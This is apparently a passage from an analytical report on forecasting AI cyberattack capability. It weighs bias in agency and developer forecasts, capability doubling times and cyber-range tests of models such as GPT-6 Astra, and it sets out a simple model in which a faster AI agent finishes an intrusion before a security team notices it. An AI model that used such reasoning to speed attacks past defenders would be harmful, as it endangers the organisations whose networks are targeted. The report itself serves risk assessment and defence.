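A security agency gets more blame for an attack it missed than for a warning that came to nothing. This gives it a reason to warn early, even when it is being honest about the odds. Suppose a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm. A warning is then worthwhile whenever

chance of attack × 10 > chance of no attack × 1

which is true for any chance above about 9%. On the British scale, "highly unlikely" means 10% to 20%, so an agency could call an attack highly unlikely and still be right to warn about it. The Five Eyes statement was a call to action, so treating it as a forecast of the most likely date asks it to do a job it was not written for. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by contrast, aims to give accessible information about AI and promote a shared understanding of it.

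Agencies can also gain money and influence from a serious threat. Martin reports that the annual review describes a £70 million centre for finding vulnerabilities and £60 million for the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. Yet the NCSC expects defenders to keep a "structural advantage", and officials acknowledged that they had not seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in vulnerabilities. An agency trying to maximise alarm would probably have left both out. Its past errors haven't all exaggerated the threat either. It was too early in expecting criminals to sell effective AI tools, but it probably underestimated how soon people without security skills could direct an automated attack.

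AI developers have reasons both to exaggerate and to understate their models' cyberattack capability, because a model that seems dangerous also seems powerful to customers and investors but is harder to release. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra brought delay as well as publicity, and Anthropic's espionage report included Claude's failures, so neither case is clear evidence of exaggeration or understatement.

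Security vendors sell protection, so they benefit when customers are worried. None of the main forecasts that give dates comes from a vendor, though vendors may influence them indirectly because the NCSC uses industry knowledge in its assessments.

The only evidence of bias in any of the three groups is that each has a motive. Nothing in the public record shows that a motive changed a number or a date in these estimates, but bias can't be ruled out, because outsiders rarely see drafts or unpublished results. A consistent bias should eventually produce errors in one direction, but too few forecasts have been scored to check.

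Late publication has a much clearer effect. Government researchers can be slow to publish, not just academics. AISI had its 4.7-month estimate internally in February 2026, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, but outsiders learned of it in May. Until then they had only the eight-month figure, which put eight-hour tasks 16 months later.

### Will the recent jumps continue?

People who use the same definitions and evidence still disagree about some questions, such as whether the jumps of 2026 are the start of a faster trend.

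The best evidence for a faster trend is that models from more than one company kept making jumps on more than one kind of test. The Astra models succeeded on Zero Energy after the April results, and METR's latest doubling time for software is about 3.6 months.

People who expect progress to slow have a good argument, since one of its causes is the growing share of computing power spent on reinforcement learning, and that share can't keep growing. They can also point out that tests on a cyber range, a simulated network, exaggerate jumps in capability, because small gains in reliability multiply over an attack's dozens of steps.

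Evidence that separates these views will take time to collect. If measured horizons can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, two trends are hard to tell apart until their horizons differ by about a factor of four. Starting from the same point in December 2026, trends with doubling times of 3.6 and 8 months would differ that much by about January 2028. Trends with doubling times of 3.6 and 4.7 months would take until the middle of 2029, though results from many models would shorten the wait.

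If horizons keep doubling every three or four months through the end of 2027, that would be evidence against the predicted slowdown, while a return to doubling every eight months over that period would be evidence against a lasting acceleration.

### Do the results carry over to defended networks?

Sceptics can point out that Zero Energy has no security team, as Thesis9 stresses, and that GPT-6 Astra has not improved at avoiding detection. A competent security team could therefore stop many attacks that succeed in the laboratory.

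The best reply is that an attacker can beat defenders by being quick as well as by being quiet. Suppose a security team has a 10% chance each hour of noticing an intruder and shutting them out. The chance of finishing an attack that takes t hours is then

0.9ᵗ

GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, which gives it about a 1% chance of succeeding against this hypothetical team. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, which gives it about a 20% chance, and its fastest run would have had a 57% chance. The newer model would therefore do far better without being any stealthier. The calculation may overstate the attacker's chances, because working faster may also set off more alarms per hour.

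The estimates also depend on how many networks are actively defended. A model that fails against a bank may still succeed against thousands of firms that have nobody monitoring their networks.

If the best models repeatedly failed against a competent defending team, even with enough time and attempts, that would count against the view that laboratory results carry over to real attacks. Sceptics would have to reconsider if an agent regularly reached its goal before the defenders could respond, or if investigators traced a serious breach of a well-monitored company to an agent that had worked without expert help.

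### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

The NCSC argues that defenders have an advantage because they own or run the system under attack. They can monitor it, change it and decide what counts as normal behaviour, while an intruder has to work with the system as it is. Martin describes an encouraging early trial, Project DROMOS, in which the British government used AI to find weaknesses in its own networks. Officials planned a four-week pilot, then extended it to live systems, where it found hundreds of potential security problems, some critical.

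The argument that AI favours attackers rests on the difference between finding a flaw and fixing it. DROMOS's reported results are discoveries, and someone still has to check each one and fix the flaw. The NCSC gave only a "remote chance", at most 5%, that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, has argued that people know how to build secure products but that companies don't have enough commercial reason to do so. AI doesn't obviously change those commercial incentives.

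For a flaw that has become public, the outcome depends on a race:

days exposed = days to install the fix − days to build an exploit

If a company takes 14 days to install a fix and attackers take five to exploit the flaw, the company is exposed for nine days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure rises to 13 days. If the company also cuts its own time to three days, it is exposed for two, so it is safer than before either side had AI. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC now wants IT teams to install fixes within hours.

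Current tests can't settle this because, as Sperisen and colleagues point out, evaluations that test only attack don't measure what defenders gain. A rise in successful attacks on organisations that use AI well and install fixes promptly would count against optimism about defence. The pessimistic view would be weakened if successful attacks on small, understaffed organisations fell while the number of attempts kept rising.
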